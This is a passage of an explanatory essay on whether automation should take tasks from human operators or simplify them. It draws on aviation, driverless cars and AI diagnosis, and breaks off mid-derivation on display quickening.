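# Keeping human operators in the loop: should automation reduce workload or simplify the task?

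## What automation can do for an operator

The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of air traffic control, defines automation as a device or system that fully or partly does a job that a human operator used to do. The operator is the person responsible for running the machine or process, such as a pilot, a driver, a clinician or, more recently, someone who supervises AI agents. Under this definition, what counts as automation changes over time. Hardly anyone now thinks of a car's electric starter as automation, although it replaced a hand crank. Cruise control still counts because drivers still do the same job by foot.

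Automation can reduce an operator's workload by taking over a task, or it can leave the task with the operator and make it simpler. When an airliner lands in fog, for example, an autopilot function called autoland can fly the approach and touchdown while the pilot keeps hands off the controls and watches for faults. Alternatively, the pilot can fly the landing while looking through a head-up display (HUD), a transparent screen that lays flight information over the view ahead. The pilot steers towards a guidance cue, a symbol that a computer keeps moving to show where to steer next.

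Removal and simplification overlap somewhat, because the cue also removes a task. Without it, the pilot would have to compare position, heading and rate of descent and work out a correction. The computer now does that, and the pilot steers. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens when the person stops working. During an autoland, the aircraft still lands if the pilot's attention wanders, provided nothing breaks, whereas an aircraft flown with the HUD soon leaves its path if the pilot stops steering.

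### The control loop

Landing an aircraft requires a control loop, in which a person or machine senses the aircraft's position, decides on a correction, acts on the controls, checks the result and starts again. Machines ran control loops on their own long before computers. The flyball governor on a steam engine had weights that swung outwards as the engine sped up, which reduced the steam supply. Medieval clockwork had no control loop, because no part of it measured the result and its gears moved the same way whatever happened.

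A person is in the loop when their own perceptions and actions are a necessary part of the cycle, as when driving a manual car through rush-hour traffic (Barshi, 2024, *In, On, and Out of the Loop*). The owner of a coffee maker on a timer is out of the loop, since it brews while they sleep. Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, finds it much harder to be "on the loop", where a supervisor controls nothing directly in normal running but must notice a failure and step in. If the owner had to supervise the coffee maker all night, the machine would need to show which state it was in. The owner would need to know the order of the states, when the next change was due and what might prevent it, and would probably set an alarm to check each one. Pilots do something similar with the flight management system, the computer that runs much of a modern flight.

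An operator who monitors automation can drop out of the loop without knowing it. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe a Pan American Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged while the aircraft was cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic. The crew were nominally supervising it, but it disengaged so gently that they didn't notice. The aircraft went into a steep spiral and lost 30,000 feet before they recovered.

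An aircraft has several control loops, one inside another, so it also matters which loop one means. Wiener and Curry describe them from fastest to slowest. The innermost loop damps yaw, a side-to-side swing of the nose. Yaw usually needs correcting faster than a human can manage, so a built-in device does it and the crew has no control over it. The next loop is moment-to-moment steering, by hand or by autopilot, followed by navigation. The outermost loop covers occasional large decisions, such as whether to divert around bad weather. A pilot at cruise is normally out of the inner loops and in the outer ones, and nobody objects to this. Designers start to disagree about final approach, because it needs quick corrections and leaves little room for error.

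### Workload

Workload is how much of a person's limited attention and effort a job takes up at a given moment. Specialists have proposed more precise definitions, but Young (2021), in *In search of the redline*, reports no real consensus after decades of work. He does find wide agreement that workload has several dimensions and on the main ways to measure it. Young, in *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, finds that most definitions describe a balance between the demands of the task and the resources the person has to meet them, such as attention, skill, experience or technical support. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, still saw enough uncertainty to survey the field and propose a new definition.

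Workload is therefore different from the difficulty of a task, because it also depends on the person and whatever else is going on. In an example from Wiener and Curry, an aircraft is 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour. It needs 50 gallons to get there and has 40. The arithmetic is easy, and in calm cruise it takes up almost none of the pilot's capacity. During a rough approach, with a controller talking, the same sum may overload the same pilot. A novice will also have a higher workload than a veteran flying an identical approach, because the veteran has more skill to meet the same demands.

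The best-known way to measure it is to ask. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, collected ratings of ten possible factors across sixteen experiments, which ran from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The questionnaire that came out of this work has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks he or she performed. Before the ratings count, each person goes through all fifteen pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to his or her own sense of workload. The number of times a scale wins, from zero to five, is its weight. The score is the weighted average:

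W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Here r is a rating from 0 to 100 and w is its weight. Suppose a pilot rates mental demand 70 with weight 5, time pressure 60 with weight 4, effort 50 with weight 3, poor performance 30 with weight 2, frustration 40 with weight 1, and physical demand 20 with weight 0. The products add up to 840, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 56. People mean different things by "hard work", and weighting the ratings reduces the variation between raters.

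Experimenters can also add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds, and tell the person to put the main job first. If responses to the tone slow down or stop, the main job is probably using up the person's spare capacity. But the tone is itself extra work, and people usually give ratings after the event, so the ratings can miss ten bad seconds in an otherwise tolerable ten minutes. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, names quick and reliable workload measurement as an unsolved problem for any machine meant to take over when its operator has too much to do.

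Automation can reduce workload by taking over a task or by simplifying it. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), written by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts to advise the American authorities on future air traffic control, described two ways to help a busy pilot on an instrument approach. A radar operator on the ground could follow the aircraft and radio headings and rates of descent to the pilot, or a cockpit computer, of a type then sold as the "Zero Reader", could continuously show what bank and pitch changes to make. Either way, the pilot still flies the aircraft but has less to work out. Autoland would replace nearly all the effort of steering with the effort of monitoring. Both kinds of landing could in principle get the same score on a workload questionnaire, which does not measure the difference in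 who acts and who decides.

### Too little to do

Reducing workload helps an operator who is close to the limit, but the lowest workload is not necessarily the best. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and "very little to do". Researchers call the resulting state underload. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them.

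Fitts and colleagues had already strongly criticized having a person watch while a machine works. They wrote that people become inattentive and bored during long inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. If an alarm then forces the watcher to attend, he or she cannot make an intelligent decision without having understood the traffic both at that moment and for a short time before it. They concluded that monitoring is one of the worst work situations for anyone who has to stay alert, and that tasks should be interesting and give people something to do. They proposed that machines should instead check people and block any breach of a basic safety rule, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Their evidence on monitoring was weaker than their tone implied. The same report lists poor human monitoring as a hypothesis that needs testing at power plants and military lookout posts,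 and Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected readers to dispute it.

People dislike idleness, but it is less clear why it should harm their performance. Boredom is one possible explanation. Young has worked on another, malleable attentional resources, in which a person's capacity to attend shrinks when a task demands little, leaving less attention available for a sudden demand than if they had been busy. Young cautions that the theory, and perhaps underload in general, may be specific to automation. If so, the harm may come less from low demand than from a machine doing the work.

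Wiener and Curry drew the trade-off as a square. One side runs from manual to automatic control, the other from manual to automatic monitoring. They wrote "high workload" and "fatigue" in the corner where the pilot does all the flying and monitoring, and "boredom", "complacency" and "erosion of competence" in the opposite corner, where machines do both. The drawing has no numbers and no marked best point.

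### A list and a scale for dividing the work

Designers have long wanted a rule for deciding which jobs to give to the machine. The oldest tool still in common use is the Fitts list, from the 1951 report. It lists six things that humans do better: detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. It also lists five things that machines do better: responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning from rules to cases (which includes computation), and doing many things at once.

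Some entries were based on measurements. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a corrective movement after they were shown their instruments. An automatic pilot would have been much quicker. Read literally, the list gives a simple procedure for splitting the job into functions and assigning each one to the human or the machine, whichever does it better.

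Parts of the Fitts list are out of date. Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and by 2014 Sheridan judged that modern sensors and computers clearly exceeded people on many of the points that had gone to humans. Updating the list would fix that, but it would not answer the objection Dekker and Woods (2002) raise in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, whose title plays on the list's nickname, "men are better at, machines are better at". They object to the idea of substitution itself, arguing that a machine that takes over a function also changes the rest of the job, because it changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking "who does what", they would ask how to make people and machines get along.

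Such lists overlook the human errors that a machine's failure can cause, as a 1979 accident recounted by Wiener and Curry shows. When an engine fails on a twin-propeller aircraft just after take-off, a hurried crew may shut down the wrong one. A device called autofeather is meant to prevent this by sensing the loss of power and turning that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind, leaving the crew to secure the dead engine. On a Swift Aire flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on the right engine, which was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life. Any version of the Fitts list would assign fast, routine detection to the machine, but here the machine's failure led the crew to make the error it was meant to prevent.

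The other classic tool replaces the either-or choice with degrees. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about remotely controlled underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms, where a distant person and a computer on board had to share the work. Their scale of levels of automation has ten steps. The choice of another airport when the planned one closes makes a convenient example:

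| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the pilot finds and compares the airports |
| 2 | Lists all the airports within reach |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Sets course for it if the pilot approves |
| 6 | Sets course unless the pilot objects within a fixed time |
| 7 | Sets course, then always informs the pilot |
| 8 | Sets course and informs the pilot only on request |
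| 9 | Sets course and informs the pilot only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Sets course and takes no account of the pilot |

Sheridan wrote in 2014 that staying in the loop is "not a binary choice", and the scale lets people state the degree. His 2014 version has nine steps and omits the old step 9, so "level 9" is ambiguous unless the version is given. The right step depends on the job. The National Research Council thought most people would want an alarm clock at step 7 or higher and a baby-sitting robot at step 2 or 1, if they wanted the robot at all.

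The scale is hard to apply consistently to the fog landing, though. The guidance cue fits step 4 well enough, since the computer offers one correction and the pilot makes it. Autoland looks like step 5 if the unit is the whole landing, because the pilot approves it by switching it on. If the unit is a single correction, autoland is somewhere near step 8, because it makes each one without asking. The scale also has only one dimension, so any increase in the machine's role looks like a decrease in the person's, and it combines deciding and acting in a single number.

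Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with the last problem in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, which makes the two landings much easier to compare. In both, instruments gather the aircraft's position, and a computer analyses it and selects a correction. Autoland then carries out the correction, but with the HUD the pilot does this. With a plainer HUD, which shows an outline of the runway and a marker for the aircraft's path but no cue, the pilot would also choose the correction. So a simplified task can contain a lot of automation, most of it in the early stages. The model raises the question of whether a pilot who follows a computed cue is still deciding anything, but doesn't settle it.

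The stages are based on a model of the human mind as an information processor, and the main criticism is of that model. Jamieson and Skraaning, endorsing a point by David Kaber, doubt that such models describe what operators do in complex systems, and write of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions and real-life observations. They want room for other ideas, including trust and teamwork. A level of automation also does not show whether the operator or the automation has authority. On the Airbus A320, pilots can override the system that keeps the aircraft within its flight limits only by switching off certain flight control computers, whereas the crew of a Boeing 777 can override the corresponding limits.

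### The question in 1980

By 1980 cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate most of what a crew did by hand. Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Curry, of NASA, wrote that the question was no longer whether a function could be automated but whether it should be. They suspected that cockpit automation "may have already passed the point of optimality". The idea is that the first automatic devices make flying safer, later ones add less, and eventually another one does more harm than good.

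Wiener and Curry saw benefits in automation. They credited the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain, with a dramatic fall in such crashes after the US Congress required it in 1974, despite its false alarms. They also took the financial benefits seriously, since by one analysis a 3% saving in fuel could raise a large American airline's profits by 23%. But they also described a series of accidents and incidents. One crew entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one, and neither the crew nor the navigation computer detected the error until after take-off. On another flight, the autopilot pitched the aircraft sharply down 500 feet above the ground, and the pilot, though fully aware of it, did not react until the position was critical. Such cases show that automation brings its own kinds of error. They cannot show the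 point at which automation's benefits peak, because nobody had counted the accidents that the same devices prevented, and Wiener and Curry offered their claim about that point as a suspicion.

Wiener and Curry used landing in low visibility as an example of designers disagreeing on principle. Supporters of the head-up display (HUD) wanted the pilot in the control loop, already looking outside when the runway appeared. Supporters of autoland thought a pilot's intervention could only add error. Some European airlines had begun to combine the two, with the autopilot flying and the pilot monitoring through a HUD. Wiener and Curry took neither side. They asked when a person should be part of the loop and how including or excluding that person would affect safety, comfort and economy, goals that stay the same whether the pilot or the autopilot is flying.

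They could not answer the question because they did not know whether a person who is monitoring detects a failure sooner or later than a person who is flying, or how long it takes to go from watching to acting. They also wondered how reliable the machine ought to be, and guessed that moderately reliable devices might be the most dangerous. Operators expect a poor device to fail and become adept at handling its failures, while a nearly perfect device seldom requires them to step in. A moderately reliable device can seem nearly perfect until it fails, and the operator may then be unable to cope.

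## The case for taking the operator out of the task

In 1980, supporters of autoland thought that a pilot's intervention could only add error. Engineers have since made the same case for cars, fighter aircraft and medical diagnosis. They argue that people cause many accidents and are too slow for some tasks. They also argue that people are bad at monitoring machines, so the worst arrangement is a half-automated system that relies on a person to catch its failures. Finally, they argue that once a machine does a job better than a person, adding the person can make the result worse.

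### Counting human error

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between 2005 and 2007 its investigators examined several thousand crashes and recorded one "critical reason" for each, often the last failure in the chain of events. In *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*, Singh (2015) assigned that reason to the driver in 94% of them. Failures to notice something were the most common, followed by bad decisions such as driving too fast. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, argues that decades of enforcement and advertising have "only chipped away" at these lapses of attention, whereas a driverless car removes them entirely.

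However, 94% is not the share of crashes that automation would prevent. Singh warned that the critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor an assignment of blame. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit bend, investigators will record the late braking but may not record the lighting. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, objected in 2022 that citing the number relieves everyone else of responsibility, including the people who design cars and roads.

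The number also covers only crashes, so it leaves out the times a driver prevented one. As an invented example, suppose that over some distance drivers have 100 crashes, 94 of them through their own errors, and avoid 10,000 hazards that other people or the road created. A machine that made none of the drivers' errors but missed 1% of those hazards would prevent 94 crashes and cause 100 new ones. People do catch many problems. NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that airline pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights. Almost none of those flights appear in accident statistics.

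To know whether removing the operator would help, we have to compare how often the machine and the person fail at the same job. The share of accidents blamed on operators doesn't provide that comparison. Supporters can now make it for cars, and in a few emergencies it is easy because the person could not have acted at all.

### Emergencies that leave no time to act

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they faint in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force, Lockheed Martin and NASA built the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

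The system uses the aircraft's position, its motion and a stored terrain map to repeatedly calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that instant. It does nothing while this escape path clears the ground by a safety margin. When the path is about to touch the margin, the autopilot flies the escape and then returns control to the pilot. Because the trigger is not a fixed height or speed, an aircraft can fly very low over flat ground without setting it off, while a steep dive can set it off thousands of feet up.

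A rough calculation shows why the pilot is too slow. Take an F-16 diving at 250 metres a second (about 560 miles an hour) at 30 degrees below the horizontal. If it pulls up at five times the force of gravity, its path curves with a radius of about 1,600 metres, and it loses 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres, before it levels out. It also loses 125 metres for every second before the pull begins. The disoriented pilots in Fitts and colleagues' report needed 1.55 seconds on average to begin a correction. The aircraft would lose about 190 metres in that time, so a disoriented pilot needs nearly twice as much height as the computer does, and an unconscious pilot cannot recover from any height.

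The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose. An early recovery would spoil an attack, and pilots would learn to switch the system off. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that runs its fighter fleet, requires that the system "only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". A warning has to come earlier, because the pilot needs time to hear it, understand it and respond, so it will sometimes sound when the pilot already has the situation under control. An automatic recovery doesn't need that extra time, so its designers can avoid most of these false alarms.

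Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly older count, which begins in September 2014, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. That estimate comes from one of the system's developers, and the count of saves comes with no figure for unwanted activations. The saves are hard to dispute, though some of the pilots might have pulled up in time. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes one who had passed out and could not have done so.

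Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot for only a few seconds. Defence Blog reports that it runs in the background, needs no action from the pilot and has an override. The pilot flies while the machine monitors, which is close to the proposal by Fitts and colleagues that machines should check people. The system's record supports automatic control once the pilot has run out of time, but it doesn't show that the rest of the flight would be safer without the pilot.

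Garmin, a maker of cockpit electronics, built its emergency Autoland for light aircraft that often carry one pilot and passengers who cannot fly. Airline autoland needs a crew to set it up and supervise it. Garmin's system can start itself, or a passenger can press a button if the pilot collapses. It picks a suitable airport, announces the emergency by radio, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. Garmin introduced it in 2019, and more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine.

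Garmin Autoland first activated in service in December 2025, on a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air over Colorado. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test* reports that the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and the system started automatically. The aircraft landed safely near Denver. However, AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that neither of the two pilots was incapacitated. After some initial confusion, they left the system on and monitored it because the flying conditions were complex. The flight shows that the system can complete a real emergency landing, although two pilots were there to take over if it had failed. A passenger whose only pilot was incapacitated would have no such backup, but would also have no better option, so even a fairly unreliable autoland would be worth having.

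### Cars that need a watching driver

Most driving leaves people enough time to act, so the case for driverless cars depends more on drivers' attention than on their reaction speed. The engineering body SAE International sorts automated cars into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work this way. At Level 3, which is still very rare, drivers can stop watching but must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car does all the driving under certain conditions and needs no supervision.

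Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, started in 2009 and at first considered selling something close to Level 2. In 2012 it lent cars that could drive themselves on freeways to employees who didn't work on the project. The employees promised to watch the road the whole time, and they knew cameras in the car were recording them. The project's monthly report for October 2015 described one of them turning round at 65 miles an hour to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told Reuters in 2017 that others had napped or put on makeup. He said they found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was going on around them.

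Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, argued in 2015 that the better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver becomes. His argument is close to Wiener and Curry's guess that moderately reliable devices might be the most dangerous. Google dropped the Level 2 idea instead of trying to improve the system, and began working on a car that would never need its passenger to drive.

The employees' behaviour is weak evidence by itself, because a company with a product to promote selected the stories and had no comparison group. Stronger evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president, David Harkey, called the technology "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). Its researchers compared BMW and Nissan cars that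 had partial automation with cars that had only simpler aids, such as a system that stops the car drifting out of its lane. The BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer crashes. The Nissans with it had fewer on freeways and similar roads, but also on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers would seldom have switched it on. Something else about the cars or their owners may therefore explain the difference.

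Level 2 has not produced the safety gain one would expect if machines steered well and people watched them well, though these results don't show that it is worse than ordinary driving. IIHS's explanation is that supervision is monotonous and tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Carmakers could make sure that drivers watch, for example with cameras that track the eyes. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reported that the safeguards tested were not robust enough. So the finding applies to partial automation as companies have sold it, and better safeguards might improve the results.

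### Cars without a driver

Waymo has published far more data on driverless cars than any other company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
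|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Over the whole distance, this means about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 the benchmark would predict. Waymo counts all such crashes, regardless of fault. Single-vehicle injury crashes fell by 97% and those at intersections by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

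The benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. They also raised the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. They did not make this adjustment for the most serious crashes, which probably makes the human record look slightly better than it is.

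IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside analysis, supports the same conclusion with data from about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

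The comparison with humans has several weaknesses. It covers city streets but not freeways. The mileage data cannot be adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars rely on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare to compare separately. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

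The largest uncertainty is which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people and old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo correctly considers this the right comparison for measuring its effect on current traffic. But someone choosing between removing the driver and helping the driver would want to know how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo compares its collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but it has no crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The published figures are therefore strong evidence that driverless cars are safer on city streets than the average driver, but weaker evidence that they are safer than a well-designed car that keeps its driver busy, because nobody has made that comparison.

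### Where driverless cars have failed

Several failures in 2026 do not show up in the injury figures. American drivers must stop for a school bus showing its red lights and stop arms, but Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped and then drove on. The company recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to fix the software. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 9, 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. A separate investigation concerns a child whom a Waymo car struck near a school in Santa Monica in January. The car was travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked, and the child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB.

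The cars have also had trouble with road works. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a June recall of nearly 3,900 cars after the software failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere but planned to keep testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

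Waymo said that the November construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they don't contradict the crash data. But they do show that machine error differs from human error, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software and may misread the same closure that a single human driver would misread once. The company can also correct all its cars at once, unlike human drivers, but the school bus and construction zone incidents show that the correction may fail.

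Driverless cars also still depend on people. A Waymo car that cannot interpret a scene sends a question to a remote assistant, and the car's software can accept or reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven companies it questioned use such staff, and that none would disclose how often the staff step in. Tesla said that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

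A case in Austin on January 12, 2026 shows how human assistance can fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and asked an assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A supporter of full automation could reasonably cite this as a case of a person adding error. A critic could reply that the software failed to recognize a school bus's signals, had to ask for help, and did not reject advice that was plainly wrong. Human drivers did no better, as they were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

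The assistant also had to make a decision without having followed the traffic beforehand, a situation Fitts and colleagues had warned about. Removing the driver eliminated the hours of monitoring but left a smaller number of sudden decisions to someone far away. Without the companies' figures on how often this happens, outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety record depends on the assistants.

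### Adding a person to a better machine

It seems obvious that a person checking a good machine should do at least as well as the machine alone. But the person can make two kinds of difference, correcting some of the machine's wrong answers and overruling some of its right ones. If the machine is right with probability a, the person fixes a share f of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers, the accuracy of the pair is:

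a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

Suppose an operator fixes 30% of a machine's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. If the machine alone is right 60% of the time, the operator raises accuracy to 69%. If it is right 90% of the time, the operator lowers accuracy to 88.5%, because there are few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil. This operator helps only when the machine is right less than about 86% of the time. An operator who could tell exactly when the machine was wrong would always help, so the case for removing the operator depends on how well people can judge this.

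*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with that better performer, the combination gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose among options, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended to show gains. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems were much weaker than current ones. If the pattern holds, adding a person should lower performance in more cases as AI gets stronger.

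Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found something similar in medicine. They gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than the others, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only the usual sources. The physicians had no special training in using GPT-4, so the result may reflect how they used it more than what a combination can achieve.

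In October 2026 Microsoft published a much larger comparison in the journal *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. It starts with a patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests while tracking their cost, and makes a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency cases, it was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the physicians.

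The size of the gap depends on the comparison. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint that introduced Microsoft's system, reported that it was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In the 2026 study, where physicians could consult reference materials, it was a little over twice as accurate on the difficult cases. Those physicians also worked alone, although specialists or teams usually handle such cases, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes. Much of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the difficult cases, and the panel of agents added about four points.

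In the study, the system and the physicians exchanged written messages with a simulation of the case file, not with real patients, and the simulation could make up a plausible answer when the file had none. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the emergency cases all came from admitted patients with a clear final diagnosis, which leaves out many emergency department patients. When clinicians reviewed 71 of these cases, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13. The researchers did not measure whether treatment was safe or whether patients got better. A physician also has to examine the patient, notice what the patient has not mentioned, and decide what to do while the diagnosis is still uncertain.

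The main comparison also did not test the claim that a physician would lower the system's score. It measured the system and the physicians separately, and a large gap between them makes a loss more likely but doesn't show that one occurs. Some physicians may still catch errors that the system makes with complete confidence. Google has moved closer to clinical practice with AMIE, a medical AI system that took part in real urgent-care visits while physicians watched live. Inc. Russia reports that the study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its recommendations with the physicians' decisions.

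## The case for simplifying the task and leaving it with the operator

The medical comparisons examine what a doctor adds to a machine that can already do the whole job. Engineers in the 1950s usually started with a person who was already steering the aircraft, submarine or gun turret, and asked how a machine could help. Some left the person at the controls and had the machine do the hardest mental work. Later writers defended the same choice for a different reason: an operator who keeps acting stays aware of what is going on and is ready when something breaks. Making the work easier can conflict with keeping the operator aware, because the work can become so easy that the operator no longer has to think about it.

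### The operator as a simple amplifier

Birmingham and Taylor (1954), in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, observed that people respond more precisely and consistently when their task is simpler, at least over short periods. They worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory and wanted a general rule for designing anything that a person steers. Their rule was that the operator should only have to act as a simple amplifier, moving the control in proportion to the error they see. The machine should do any harder mathematics.

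They described two ways of simplifying the operator's task, unburdening and aided tracking. Unburdening relieves the operator of acting as an integrator, which means adding up many small changes over time. If a gunner's handle sets the position of the crosshairs and the target crosses at a steady speed, the gunner has to keep turning the handle for as long as the target moves. If the handle sets the speed of the crosshairs instead, the gunner can find the right setting and hold the handle there, because the machine does the adding up. In aided tracking, one movement of the handle changes both position and speed, so a gunner who has fallen behind catches up and speeds up at the same time.

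Quickening gives operators immediate knowledge of the effects of their own actions. It helps most with vehicles that respond slowly or keep moving after the operator lets go. Take a small spacecraft with no friction to slow it down, whose control sets its sideways acceleration. Let x be its distance from the line it should follow and u the operator's command. Then x'' = u, where x' is the spacecraft's sideways speed and x'' its acceleration. An operator who acts as a simple amplifier pushes back in proportion to the displayed position, so u = −x, which gives:

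x'' + x = 0

The spacecraft accelerates towards the line, crosses it at its top speed, goes just as far out on the other side and comes back. Each full swing takes about 6.3 seconds (2π), and the swings never die down. To stop them, the operator has to start braking before the spacecraft reaches the line, which means judging its speed as well as its position.

A quickened display includes the speed. Suppose it shows x + 2x' and the operator responds exactly as before. Now u = −(x + 2x'), which gives:

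x'' + 2x' + x = 0

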